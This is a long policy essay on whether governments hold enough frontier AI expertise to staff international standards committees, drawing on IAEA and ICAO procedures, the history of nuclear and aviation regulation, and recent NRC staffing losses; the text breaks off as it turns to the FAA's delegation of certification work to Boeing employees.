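# Whether governments hold enough frontier AI expertise to staff expert standards committees

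## The question and the terms it uses

Governments agree on many of the world's safety rules for nuclear power and civil aviation through committees of experts they nominate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) run the best-known of these committees, and many committee members come from national regulators that have their own technical staff. Since 2023, researchers, heads of government and some AI companies have proposed a similar body for frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them.

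The proposal assumes that states have experts to send, which is not obvious. Most people who understand the leading models work for developers, the companies that train them. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), a United Nations University working paper, observed that safety expertise and computing power are concentrated in a few private companies, mostly American, and that this limits what international regulators, especially the UN, can do. Whether governments hold enough expertise to fill the seats depends a good deal on what "enough" means.

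### Safety standards and the committees that approve them

A safety standard states in writing how safe an activity has to be, or what the people running it should do to make it that safe. Some standards are more binding than others. The IAEA publishes Safety Fundamentals, which state principles, Safety Requirements, which state what operators and regulators must do, and Safety Guides, which recommend ways of doing it. Under its *Terms of Reference*, the IAEA's Commission on Safety Standards, a group of senior officials, endorses the Fundamentals and Requirements before the agency's Board of Governors approves them, while the Guides are issued under the Director General's authority. ICAO's equivalents are its Standards and Recommended Practices, which fill 19 technical annexes. National regulators implement and enforce them, as Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, an essay in favour of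 an "ICAO for AI", explains.

For frontier AI, a standard might specify which tests a developer must run before release, what result requires it to add safeguards, or how it must isolate a model during testing. Governments decide who has to comply, who inspects, and what penalty follows a failure. Standards cannot settle those questions, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out.

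An expert standards committee is a standing body of specialists, nominated by states, that reviews and approves technical safety standards. The IAEA has five, covering nuclear safety, radiation safety, transport safety, waste safety, and emergency preparedness. According to the IAEA's *Terms of Reference of the Safety Standards Committees*, members approve the proposal for a new standard, the draft text before it goes to all member states for comment, and the text again before final endorsement. The agency also expects members to consult in their own countries and present a national view. Fewer people qualify as members because they have to both review technical work and represent a state.

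Industry also takes part in nuclear standards, but mostly as an observer. The World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), a trade body, has had observer status at the IAEA for over 20 years. It describes the transport committee as made up of national regulators and observer organisations. Observers can argue and supply facts, but only members can approve standards.

By contrast, the members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, are national standards bodies, many of them private associations. Companies can place engineers on the technical panels these bodies run, so a developer's employee can be part of a national delegation. OpenAI takes part in the joint ISO/IEC subcommittee on artificial intelligence, according to its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

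A committee that companies can join should have little trouble getting frontier expertise, but the people who know most about the product also have a stake in how strict the rule is. States that nominate the members can keep developers out of the decision only if they can find other people who understand the draft.

### The proposal to copy the IAEA and ICAO

Two early papers set out the idea in the summer of 2023. In one of them, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) sketched four possible institutions. One of these, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set international safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. They likened it to ICAO, the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering.

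The paper acknowledges that standard-setting among many states is slow while frontier AI moves quickly, so the organisation might need to work with faster-moving expert bodies. On urgent risks, a smaller group might have to start first, either the states with frontier AI or "aligned states with relevant expertise". This comes close to conceding that many states would not have the experts at the outset. For a scientific commission, another of its four proposed institutions, the paper calls for people who work at the cutting edge of the technology. It also warns that if states nominated those people, as they do for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, AI would have no discipline as robust as climate science to resist political interests. These two concerns are in tension, since most people at the cutting edge do not work for governments.

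*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization modelled on ICAO and its maritime counterpart. It would certify states rather than companies, checking whether each state's own oversight met minimum standards that states had already agreed. Certified states could refuse imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states, and could also withhold specialised chips from them. The paper draws a contrast with an IAEA model that matters a great deal for staffing. Domestic regulators, rather than an international organisation, would apply the standards and deal with the companies, because states with leading developers do not want international monitors taking technical secrets.

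An ICAO-style system needs competent people on the committee and in every national regulator that has developers to supervise, so Trager and colleagues recommended that states build up regulatory capacity at home. For states that could not, they suggested that the international organisation might monitor companies as a service. An IAEA-style system would rely more on international staff.

Company staff helped write even these two proposals for how states should govern AI. Four of the eleven people who signed the paper by Ho and colleagues worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and a fifth was an OpenAI contractor. Two of the twelve on the paper by Trager and colleagues worked at Microsoft.

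Critics of the analogies have mostly argued that they fit AI poorly. The UN University paper held that no existing institution could simply be "copy-pasted". Regroup Playbook's essay accepts that nuclear power offers lessons but points out that the IAEA polices scarce physical materials and state-run plants, whereas anyone with a copy of an AI model can copy it again. The essay prefers the aviation analogy because of the Chicago negotiations of 1944, where American and British delegates could not agree on routes and fares but their technical subcommittees settled weather reporting, air traffic control and pilot licensing. On that reading, a standards committee can make progress during a commercial dispute. This assumes that its members know the subject, and the delegations of 1944 could evidently supply such people.

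By late November 2026 no such committee for frontier AI existed. The closest thing to a founding text was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September. Its 22 signatories asked UN member states to "explore creating" an institution able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. They also asked governments to ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity and expertise, which suggests they did not think all countries already had it. Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched the call with the Finnish president, compared the institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the call does not create an agency or set thresholds, as Hindustan Times'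 *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* noted. The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, were not among the signatories at launch, nor were Britain and France.

Singapore's foreign minister then suggested a UN framework convention, modelled on the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) for technical standards and the IAEA for verification, Biometric Update reported. In October around 400 scientists called for a body to oversee standards for containing AI systems with strong hacking skills, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Six states, this time including France, joined ten AI companies in a "Paris call" whose signatories promise to develop and follow common technical standards. The American and Chinese governments again stayed out, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international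 declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce the call.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gathers evidence and does not write standards. Secretary-General António Guterres has invited specialists from developers and safety institutes to engage with it, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*. The ITU is writing security standards for AI agents, which are systems that act with some autonomy. That work covers matters such as identity, permissions and audit records, but not a general regime for testing frontier models.

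Developers have proposed their own versions. In May 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane suggested that governments could build an IAEA-like body by linking the American AI institute with its counterparts abroad (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). In July, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a US-led forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). Both ideas still need governments to supply experts. A third plan would depend on them less, if at all. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the three companies intend to set up a body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision.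 A body of this kind is the obvious fallback if states cannot staff a committee.

### Whose experts they are

Some early writers defined frontier AI by the danger it could pose. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, focused on the next generation of foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data for many uses, and on capabilities that could severely threaten public safety. Defining frontier AI as the most capable models at a given time avoids having to prove the danger first. But the models covered by this definition keep changing, so a specialist who spends a year away from the work returns to different ones. Ho and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the frontier models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. The British government's AI institute has since found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, perform about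 as well on hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

That institute is an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its official name. The British one was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 and is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one was the US AI Safety Institute, then CAISI, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). UK AISI says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. A government with such an institute would presumably look there first for a committee member.

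In-house expertise is the knowledge of people the government employs, wherever they learned it. A former OpenAI researcher on UK AISI's payroll counts as in-house. A secondee is a person on loan from an employer, such as a university or an AI developer, to which they expect to return. A contractor is a person or firm the government pays for a defined piece of work without hiring them as staff.

All of these people might give a committee the same answer to a technical question, but they differ in who will be paying them next year and in whether the government will still know the answer after they leave. A secondee from a developer may be the best-informed person available but a poor choice to represent a state in a vote on that developer's obligations.

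### Three levels of sufficiency

A government needs quite different amounts of expertise to take part in a committee, to judge a draft that others have written, and to write the draft itself.

Suppose a draft standard contains a risk threshold, a level of capability at which a developer must add safeguards. Developers already use thresholds. OpenAI, for example, rates its models' cybersecurity capabilities against levels called High and Critical. Under the hypothetical draft, a model crosses the threshold if it breaks into more than half of a set of simulated company networks, with one attempt at each.

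One delegate can follow the discussion. She knows what the threshold is for and what duty it triggers, and she can tell her ministry what the country would be agreeing to. Another delegate can see that the draft's test for the threshold is poor, because real attackers try again. A model that gets into each network on one attempt in ten has a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, of getting in at least once over twenty independent attempts, but under the draft it scores about 10 per cent and needs no extra safeguards. A third delegate can propose a better measure. He can say how many attempts the test should allow, which tools the model should have, how many hours specialists should spend drawing out its best performance, and where to put the cut-off, and he can defend these choices because he has run such tests.

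The formal task of an IAEA-style committee is to review and approve standards, which requires members who can judge them. In practice, judging and writing overlap. WNTI describes the transport committee as focused on "writing and revising" the IAEA's transport regulations. And if a delegate can only object to a bad measure, it stays under consideration until someone writes a replacement. A working committee probably needs a few members who can write standards and a larger number who can judge them, and it can include many who only take part. These participants are still useful, because states have to adopt the standard and their officials need to understand it. But if nearly all members are at that level, the committee will approve whatever the drafters bring, and in frontier AI the most likely drafters are developers.

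A headcount cannot show which level a state has reached. UK AISI reports over 100 technical staff, which is compatible with all three levels. Its statement that these staff have computing resources and priority access to leading models is more informative, because the delegate who doubts the measure needs both to find out whether she is right. Attendance figures have the same defect as headcounts. Biometric Update reports that 42 member states, 29 of them World Bank client countries, sent delegations to the June 2026 plenary of the ITU group that writes its security standards. Those numbers establish that governments, including poorer ones, can fill seats at a technical meeting, but not how many of the delegates could have found a fault in a draft.

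Fifty people who can follow a discussion of thresholds cannot replace one who can design a test, so adding up staff across levels of expertise does not show what a government can do. A single experienced tester might let a small state judge drafts on hacking, though probably not on biological weapons, and only until she takes another job. Better evidence than a headcount would be a fault that government staff found in a developer's evaluation, or a test they designed that others adopted, provided they could do the same again on a current model.

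## How the IAEA and ICAO fill their committees

In an ordinary year, a member of an IAEA standards committee spends at most ten days in its meetings. Much of the knowledge in a standard comes from people outside the committee: IAEA staff, the consultants who help write the draft, and the member's colleagues at home. To fill a seat well, a state therefore needs both a suitable person and colleagues for that person to consult. ICAO instead divides the work between a small commission and specialist panels.

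### Seats on the five IAEA committees

All five committees are open to every IAEA member state. At the start of each term (the current one covers 2024 to 2026), the IAEA invites each state to nominate five senior representatives, one for each committee, and optionally an alternate for each. A Deputy Director General then appoints the nominees. A state can instead nominate a corresponding member, who receives all documents and comments on them in writing but does not generally attend meetings. Experts may accompany representatives to meetings. Each committee normally meets twice a year, for up to five working days each time, and works in English. The nominating state normally pays all costs of taking part, although the Deputy Director General can make exceptions.

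The terms of reference call for "senior representatives" in the committee's field and set no other qualification. Each government decides whether its nominee knows enough. If a frontier AI committee copied these terms, they would allow states to fill every seat with officials who can follow a discussion but could not find a fault in a draft.

Many states do not fill all the committee places open to them. The IAEA's *TRANSSC Membership* (November 2025) lists 62 states on the transport committee, about a third of the agency's membership. Nine of them have only a corresponding member. Of the 53 with a full member, 18 named no alternate, including Sweden and Switzerland, which both run nuclear power plants. Some people also serve on more than one committee. Isabella John represents Dominica on the transport committee and also appears in the IAEA's *Members of the Radiation Safety Standards Committee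 (RASSC)*, an earlier list for the same term. Côte d'Ivoire has the same corresponding member on both committees, and France's member on radiation safety is an alternate on transport. France's overlap probably reflects related subjects more than a shortage of people, but a shortage seems the likelier reason for Dominica's.

### One standard, from proposal to endorsement

DS539 is the working name of a revised Safety Guide on licensing nuclear installations, which range from power reactors to fuel factories. It replaces a 2010 guide. The IAEA's process for developing it is well documented, and the source of expertise changes several times during that process.

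DS539 began with a document preparation profile, a proposal that sets out why a standard is needed, what it should cover and how long the work should take. Under the IAEA's 14-step manual, *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020), a technical officer at the agency prepares the profile from feedback on the existing standard, and colleagues from other departments check it. National regulators had already supplied part of the content for DS539. According to the *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2022), a forum of regulators concerned with small modular reactors had proposed changes to licensing for reactors that a manufacturer might fuel in a factory and ship to another country.

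Committee members then judged the proposal. They receive a profile at least two months before the meeting and must submit comments three weeks before it, which leaves them five or six weeks to read it and consult people in their own countries. One comment on DS539, recorded in the IAEA's *DPP-539 Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2022), came from Nasir Mughal of Pakistan's nuclear regulator. He pointed out that the guide was to cover nuclear installations in general, while the documents offered to justify it concerned power plants. Making this comment took careful reading and knowledge of the field, but not a laboratory. After the committees, the Commission on Safety Standards also has to approve the proposal before drafting starts.

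The writing itself needs surprisingly few people. The technical officer proposes outside experts, some of them suggested by committee members, and the agency's directors approve the choice. For DS539 the IAEA planned five week-long meetings of no more than six experts, with about a week of work by each expert between meetings:

5 meetings × 6 experts × (1 week in the meeting + 1 week between meetings) = 60 expert-weeks

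Agency officers were to add 25 weeks, for a total of 85, which is less than two years of one person's time. The manual does not require the outside experts to work for governments, though it refers to a separate policy on involving stakeholders.

A handful of capable writers may therefore be enough for one standard, even if dozens of states sit on the committee. But it would be risky to apply the 60-week figure to frontier AI, because the drafters of DS539 had a 2010 text that the agency still considered sound, and they planned to keep its structure. A first standard on how to test a frontier model would have no such text to build on.

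The draft went to the committees, and the technical officer had to answer each of their comments. Belgium's member on the nuclear safety committee objected to the word "should" in an appendix that listed example documents for a licence application. Belgian regulation did not require some of them, such as a prior economic study, according to the comments that the IAEA (2024) collected. Once the committees are satisfied, every member state has 120 days to comment, whether or not it has a seat on the committees. For DS539, that period ended on 25 May 2025. States must send comments through an official channel, such as the foreign ministry or the national atomic energy authority. The IAEA asks for alternative wording where appropriate, and its comment form has columns for the proposed text and the reason for the change.

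Agency staff then revise the text and record whether they accepted, modified or rejected each comment. If an observer organisation's comment conflicts with a member state's, the member state's takes precedence. On any committee with this rule where companies sit as observers, a developer's better-informed objection could lose to a government's weaker one.

At their second review, committee members are supposed to check only whether the staff dealt properly with the states' comments. The Commission on Safety Standards reviews the draft last and, according to the manual, is not expected to raise new technical points. In March 2026 the IAEA listed DS539, the licensing guide, as awaiting the commission's endorsement. Spain's nuclear regulator, CSN (2026), reported that the guide was among the documents up for review and approval at the commission's 59th meeting.

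The best technical knowledge is therefore needed early. A member who first notices a bad measure at the second review has missed two chances to change it, and a commissioner who notices it even later has to work against the procedure to fix it.

The process is also slow. The committees were due to approve the proposal in June 2022, and the commission took up the finished guide three years and nine months later. Even with the manual's minimum times and only two months of drafting, a Safety Guide takes 28 months from proposal to publication.

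A regulator's staff are the natural experts on DS539 because it covers what regulators do when they license a plant. The Belgian comment required knowledge of Belgian licensing rules, and one of the German comments that the IAEA (2025) published tidied up a cross-reference. Other IAEA drafts are harder to review. One covers the type of probabilistic analysis that estimates how a nuclear accident would affect people and the environment around a plant. A reviewer who has never done such an analysis would struggle to judge whether the recommended method is sound. A standard for testing frontier models would be more like that draft than like DS539.

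### What a member relies on at home

No single representative can be an expert in everything the IAEA's nuclear safety committee handles. In March 2026 the IAEA's list held 38 safety standards between proposal and publication. The committee was the lead or a reviewer for 29 of them, on subjects that included earthquakes, floods, ageing equipment, radioactive waste and emergency planning. It also had six security documents to look at.

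Germany's arrangements are the best documented. The federal environment ministry (BMUKN) represents the country on the committees and the commission, with support from BASE, a federal office, and GRS, a non-profit company. GRS is a technical support organisation, a body outside the regulator that provides the regulator with scientific and engineering analysis. When a draft comes out for comment, the ministry announces it in the Federal Gazette and anyone interested can propose changes, according to GRS's *Development of IAEA safety standards*. GRS compiles the replies from expert organisations, industry and the public for the ministry, and makes its own scientific and technical contributions. The ministry sends German experts to the early technical meetings whenever it can, so Germany has some influence before there is a draft for its committee member to vote on.

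GRS does this as paid, continuing work. GRS (2025) reported that under one ministry contract, from September 2023 to April 2025, its staff analysed international safety standards, followed and helped shape the IAEA's drafts, and took part in working groups of the Nuclear Energy Agency, an OECD body. Germany was closing its last reactors in the months before the contract began, but it continued to fund work on reactor standards. The ministry asks whether each draft is needed, is strict enough, and would change German practice. The last question is hard to answer without people who know the national rules in detail.

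Other countries also gather views at home. Australia's radiation protection agency, ARPANSA, opened a public consultation on DS539. Sweden's regulator circulated the draft too, and an environmental group concerned with nuclear waste replied. The group's response, *Milkas remissvar på SSM:s remissvar på remiss från IAEA* (Kahanpää, 2025), uses the IAEA's comment form and asks, among other things, that applicants present their environmental impact statement to the public. Such consultations bring in people from outside government, but officials still have to decide which comments are right. A state that asked AI developers to comment on a frontier AI draft would have to do the same, with much less experience of judging such comments.

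A generalist can do well on a committee with the support of a team at home. A senior official who could not design a test herself can still present a sound national view if four or five colleagues have read the draft and one of them has run the analysis. A specialist working alone, however brilliant, can judge only the chapters in her own field. Finding an expert to send is therefore probably a smaller part of a state's problem than building the team at home.

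The national staff who review drafts may soon have less time. The Commission on Safety Standards had asked for a more flexible and agile process in its long-term plan, and in December 2025 it supported proposals to replace two stages of document review with one and to cut the review period from 120 days to 60, according to Russia's nuclear regulator, Rostechnadzor (2025). A faster process would suit frontier AI better, but it would also favour states that already have specialists available, since 60 days is little time to find one, explain the draft and turn their answer into a national position.

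### Who employs the commission's members

The Commission on Safety Standards has stricter membership requirements than the committees below it. Under the IAEA's *Terms of Reference Commission on Safety Standards*, states nominate senior officials with responsibilities in national regulatory organisations and "recognized expertise" in the field. The Director General appoints them for four years, taking regional balance into account, and each member may bring one technical adviser.

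CSN says the commission has 25 members, each from the nuclear regulator of a different country, but it may only be restating the entry rule. Official pages name three people and their employers. Javier Dies, who represents Spain, is a commissioner of CSN. Alexey Ferapontov, who led the Russian delegation in December 2025, is deputy chairman of Rostechnadzor. Mark Kenzelmann, who has chaired the commission, is director general of the Swiss regulator ENSI. For Germany, GRS names the environment ministry but no individual, so CSN seems to count a ministry with regulatory duties as a regulator. The employers of the other 21 members are unconfirmed beyond CSN's description of the group.

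Even so, Dies, Ferapontov and Kenzelmann fit a fairly clear pattern. All three hold posts at or near the top of organisations that supervise nuclear operators, and they can put technical questions to staff who deal with such questions every week. Those staffs took decades to build. A commission for frontier AI could quickly adopt the same entry rule, but only states with a regulator or an institute working on the subject would have anyone to nominate.

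### ICAO's commission and panels

Article 56 of the Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty, requires members of the Air Navigation Commission to have "suitable qualifications and experience in the science and practice of aeronautics". The IAEA's committee terms contain no such test of competence. States nominate candidates, and the ICAO Council, the organisation's governing body, appoints them. The commission began with 12 seats and had 19 in 2025. An amendment that ICAO's Assembly adopted in 2016 provides for 21 once 128 states have ratified it.

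The commission has so few seats that most of ICAO's more than 190 member states have nobody on it at any given time. Its members are supposed to act as independent experts, whereas IAEA committee members present a national view. If a frontier AI commission adopted ICAO's rule, a state could nominate a professor without asking her to speak for a ministry.

The commission sets up panels to do the detailed work on particular subjects, such as airworthiness or dangerous goods. Panel members also serve as individual experts. Many are nominated by states, and others by international organisations such as IATA, which represents airlines, and IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations. A panel develops a proposal, the commission reviews it and consults the member states, and the Council adopts the final text by the two-thirds vote that Article 90 of the convention requires.

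Industry is more involved in drafting at ICAO than at the IAEA. IATA, IFALPA and ICAO itself are observers on the IAEA's transport committee. On an ICAO panel, people nominated by IATA and IFALPA can sit as members and help prepare the text, while governments keep the final vote. A similar arrangement would let a frontier AI body use developers' engineers where states' expertise is likely to be weakest. But companies would then help write the drafts meant to bind them, so the commission receiving those drafts would need enough members and supporting staff to notice if a panel had set a threshold too low.

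## How nuclear and aviation regulators acquired their own experts

Governments built the first nuclear reactors, so they already had people who understood the technology by the time they needed to regulate it. Private inventors built the first aeroplane, and governments had to develop expertise afterwards. Aviation is the closer precedent for frontier AI, which private companies also built first. It gives fairly good reason to think that a state can learn a technology it did not invent, but less reason to think that the state's knowledge will keep pace with industry's.

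### Nuclear regulators inherited their staff

The American nuclear programme began with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Companies did much of the work under contract. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, and Union Carbide ran a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. But the government owned the plants and controlled what the companies learned there.

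In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to take over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and factories. A year later the AEC set up a committee of scientists, led by the physicist Edward Teller, to review the dangers of reactors. The first full-scale American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, started up in 1957. Government scientists therefore had a decade to think about reactor safety before they had much of an industry to regulate.

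A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the job of licensing them. For the next 20 years the AEC both promoted and regulated the industry. Critics complained that it could not do both properly, and Congress eventually abolished it and gave its licensing work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. The AEC's regulatory staff moved to the NRC, so the new agency started with people who had reviewed reactor designs for years, though they had learned the job in an agency that also promoted nuclear power.

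The AEC's laboratories went to a different agency but continued to do safety research for the regulator. Sandia National Laboratories, for example, developed the NRC's MELCOR program, which simulates what happens when a reactor core melts. If a company submits an analysis of such an accident, the NRC can run its own and compare the two, so a committee member from the NRC does not have to take the company's figures on trust.

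Similarly, France's atomic energy commission, founded in 1945, developed reactors and for many years housed the institute that advised the safety authorities.

### Catching up with the aeroplane

The US government tried to build the first aeroplane. The War Department gave Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, $50,000 for a flying machine, which crashed into the Potomac River in December 1903. Nine days later the Wright brothers flew an aeroplane they had paid for themselves.

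Congress founded the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) in March 1915, when European aviation was well ahead of American. Britain had set up a similar committee six years earlier. NACA started with 12 unpaid members and a budget of $5,000 a year, perhaps $160,000 in today's money. The money was enough for meetings and reports, but not for a laboratory.

The laboratory came later, at Langley Field in Virginia. Its first wind tunnel, which opened in 1920, was a copy of an old British design and had a well-known fault. Small models in a wind tunnel do not behave like full-size aircraft, because the way air flows around an object depends on a quantity called the Reynolds number:

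Reynolds number = air density × speed × length ÷ viscosity

A model one-twentieth the length of the real aircraft, tested at the same speed in ordinary air, has a Reynolds number twenty times too small. Max Munk, a German engineer whom NACA had hired, proposed putting the wind tunnel inside a pressure tank. Compressing the air to twenty times its normal density makes up for the model's shorter length and hardly changes the air's viscosity. The new tunnel was working by 1923, and for several years NACA could measure things that other laboratories could not.

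NACA now had results that companies wanted. In 1926 it began inviting manufacturers to Langley each year to discuss its research. It developed an engine cover that greatly reduced the drag of air-cooled engines, and in 1933 it published measurements of 78 related wing sections for designers to choose from.

Federal regulation of aviation began in 1926, when the Air Commerce Act required the Commerce Department to license pilots and certify aircraft. NACA ran tests and published results that the regulator, the armed forces and manufacturers could all use, but it did not become the regulator itself. An AI safety institute that tests models without licensing them is in a similar position.

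NACA had a world-class instrument about eight years after its founding. The United States had a national aviation regulator eleven years after NACA's founding and nearly 23 years after the Wrights' first flight. The early stages were cheap, but costs grew with the technology. When NASA absorbed NACA in 1958, NACA had around 8,000 employees, three main laboratories and an annual budget of about $100 million, or somewhat over $1 billion today.

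Governments could catch up with aircraft makers more easily than they would with frontier AI developers. Aircraft makers in the early 1920s were small and short of money, so a modest public laboratory could own better equipment than any of them. Anyone who bought an aeroplane could take it apart, measure it and fly it. The armed forces were the industry's main customers and could insist on tests before they paid. A government that wants to study an unreleased AI model has to ask the developer for it, and the developer may well have a better laboratory than the government does.

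NACA's success did not guarantee that regulators would keep up with industry. In 1979 a DC-10 lost an engine and crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people. A National Research Council committee then examined American aircraft certification and found that the government's engineers were falling behind industry's in technical knowledge, even though the United States had been certifying aircraft for more than 50 years.

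### How many people the regulators have

The NRC had 2,477 employees in June 2026, down from 2,957 in July 2024. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026) takes these figures from *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. They include lawyers and administrators, so the technical staff is smaller. The June 2026 total is about 25 times the roughly 100 technical staff that UK AISI reports.

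About 740 people left the NRC over those two years and about 270 joined. The departure rate rose from 7.6 per cent in the 2024 fiscal year to 12.4 per cent in 2025. In June 2025, with less than four months of the fiscal year left, the NRC had forecast a rate of about 10.8 per cent.

The NRC's own count, in its *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026), covers a different period, from 1 January 2025 to 19 April 2026, when the agency lost 510 permanent employees and hired 59. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an advocacy group, estimates that the NRC had roughly 2,800 full-time equivalents at the start of that period, so the departures came to about 18 per cent of the workforce in under 16 months.

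Two-thirds of those who left had retired, and 112 had taken the government's deferred resignation offer. The NRC dismissed only four people, which is why Freedom Bunker's article objects to the word "purge", but the number of dismissals is a poor measure of how much knowledge the agency lost. The NRC's head of personnel, Jennifer Golder, told the commissioners that many of those leaving had long service and deep knowledge, and that losing so many senior leaders had created a "knowledge vacuum". The agency gave supervisors toolkits for quickly collecting information from departing staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell complained to senators that "interns and fellows" would replace the most experienced staff, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

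The losses have arguably done little harm so far. Most of the officials and outside parties the GAO interviewed said they were not worried about safety or timely reviews. The NRC approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small modular reactor, in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. NRC officials told the GAO that more efficient methods could reduce the agency's staffing needs by about 300 full-time positions, over half of the net loss.

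In EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*, Crowell replied that the agency had met its fast timetables while handling roughly one application at a time. He doubted it could do so with several different designs at once and was unsure it had the right skills for some advanced reactors. The GAO considered it too soon to assess whether the new methods make up for the lost staff. Speed is a poor test anyway, because a review can finish on time and still miss a fault that may not show for years.

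Money does not seem to be the immediate constraint on NRC staffing, since even the agency's reduced budget request for 2027 seems to provide for more people than it had in June. Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026) reported that the request is $892.3 million, about 8 per cent less than in 2026, and includes a staffing figure of 2,606. FedScoop puts the planned cut at 196 full-time employees. The comparison with June is inexact because full-time equivalents are not quite the same as headcounts.

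The NRC has started to rebuild its staff. The federal personnel office lifted the hiring freeze in January 2026, and by late April another 56 permanent recruits and returning staff were due to join, including the apprenticeship scheme's largest intake yet. Apprentices will take a long time to replace reviewers with 25 years' experience, though, and few people are left to train them.

Agencies can also hire too early. The NRC grew to about 4,000 employees by 2010 because it expected many new reactors, and most of the applications came to nothing. A government that recruits AI specialists for a future standards committee could make the same mistake. But an agency that waits until the work arrives will find, as Crowell fears, that the people it needs have gone.

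The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the world's best-known nuclear regulator, yet it lost about a sixth of its staff in two years. A count of a government's AI specialists is therefore reliable for about a year at most. The NRC could at least draw on thousands of retired staff and on universities that teach nuclear engineering.

### Outside help and the intelligent customer

Even large regulators rely on technical support organisations for some of the expertise they need. Germany's GRS, for example, helps the country's environment ministry review IAEA drafts. France had a much larger one, the radiation protection and nuclear safety institute IRSN. It employed around 1,700 people, while ASN, the regulator it advised, had around 500, so counting only ASN's staff would have left out most of the expertise behind its decisions. On 1 January 2025 France merged the two into a single authority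 with more than 2,000 staff.

The IAEA allows nuclear regulators to take outside advice, but the advice does not relieve them of their responsibilities, and they need enough core competence of their own to make informed decisions. The main requirements are in the IAEA's *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2016), known as GSR Part 1, which also requires governments to give the regulator the competence and resources to do its legal duties.

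A 2018 IAEA Safety Guide, GSG-12, links a regulator's competence to its independence, because a regulator whose staff cannot follow the technical argument will end up depending on someone who can. Under the guide, the regulator should have enough technical expertise of its own in the areas it covers, and its staff should be able to assess both the advice they pay for and the information that companies submit.

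GSG-12 calls a regulator an "intelligent customer" if it can specify, supervise and judge technical work done by outsiders. Under GSG-12, intelligent customer capability is needed before anyone signs a contract, because the regulator has to notice that there is a problem and decide whether it needs help. It then supervises the experts while they work, and at the end it has to understand, evaluate and use their advice.

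Of the three levels of sufficiency, this is closest to being able to judge a draft. Officials do not necessarily need to be able to run a test themselves, and GSG-12 allows a regulator to outsource some specialised or infrequent work permanently.

GSG-12 expects outside experts to be at least as well qualified as the regulator's own staff in the same kind of work, so officials often have to judge people who know more than they do. The guide suggests checking indirectly, by looking at an expert's earlier work for regulators, asking other experienced experts, or consulting a list of publications. If officials cannot establish that an organisation is independent, it says they should get another opinion.

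These checks work fairly well in a field with many laboratories and retired inspectors. In a small field, the experts who give the first and second opinions may have the same current or former employer. Under GSG-12, potential conflicts of interest include financial ties to the industry and work for its companies on the same or closely related questions. If the second condition were applied strictly to frontier AI, it would rule out a testing firm that is advising a developer on the evaluation the firm is meant to assess for a government.

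According to GSG-12, states with established regulators have found that they can hire people with the right degrees and years of relevant work, but that those people seldom know how to regulate unless they come from another regulator. The guide therefore says that all new staff can be expected to need some training, and that inspectors of major facilities should preferably have worked in similar ones. Regulators may hire from the companies they supervise if the recruits' roles do not compromise the regulator's independence. The guide also advises regulators to consider salaries, pensions, status and prospects so that they can compete with other employers.

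Nuclear regulators rely partly on outside experts, and the IAEA does not expect them to be self-sufficient. A government could staff a frontier AI committee the same way, with a small group of officials who can judge evidence and a larger group of outside specialists who produce it. The officials would need enough expertise to notice when the specialists had left something out.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

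American aviation relies on outsiders even more, and many of them work for the companies whose aircraft they check. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies that aircraft designs meet its safety rules, has long let manufacturers' employees do part of this work on its behalf. A Boeing engineer with this authority might check that a hydraulic system meets the rules and sign the finding for the FAA, while Boeing pays her salary.

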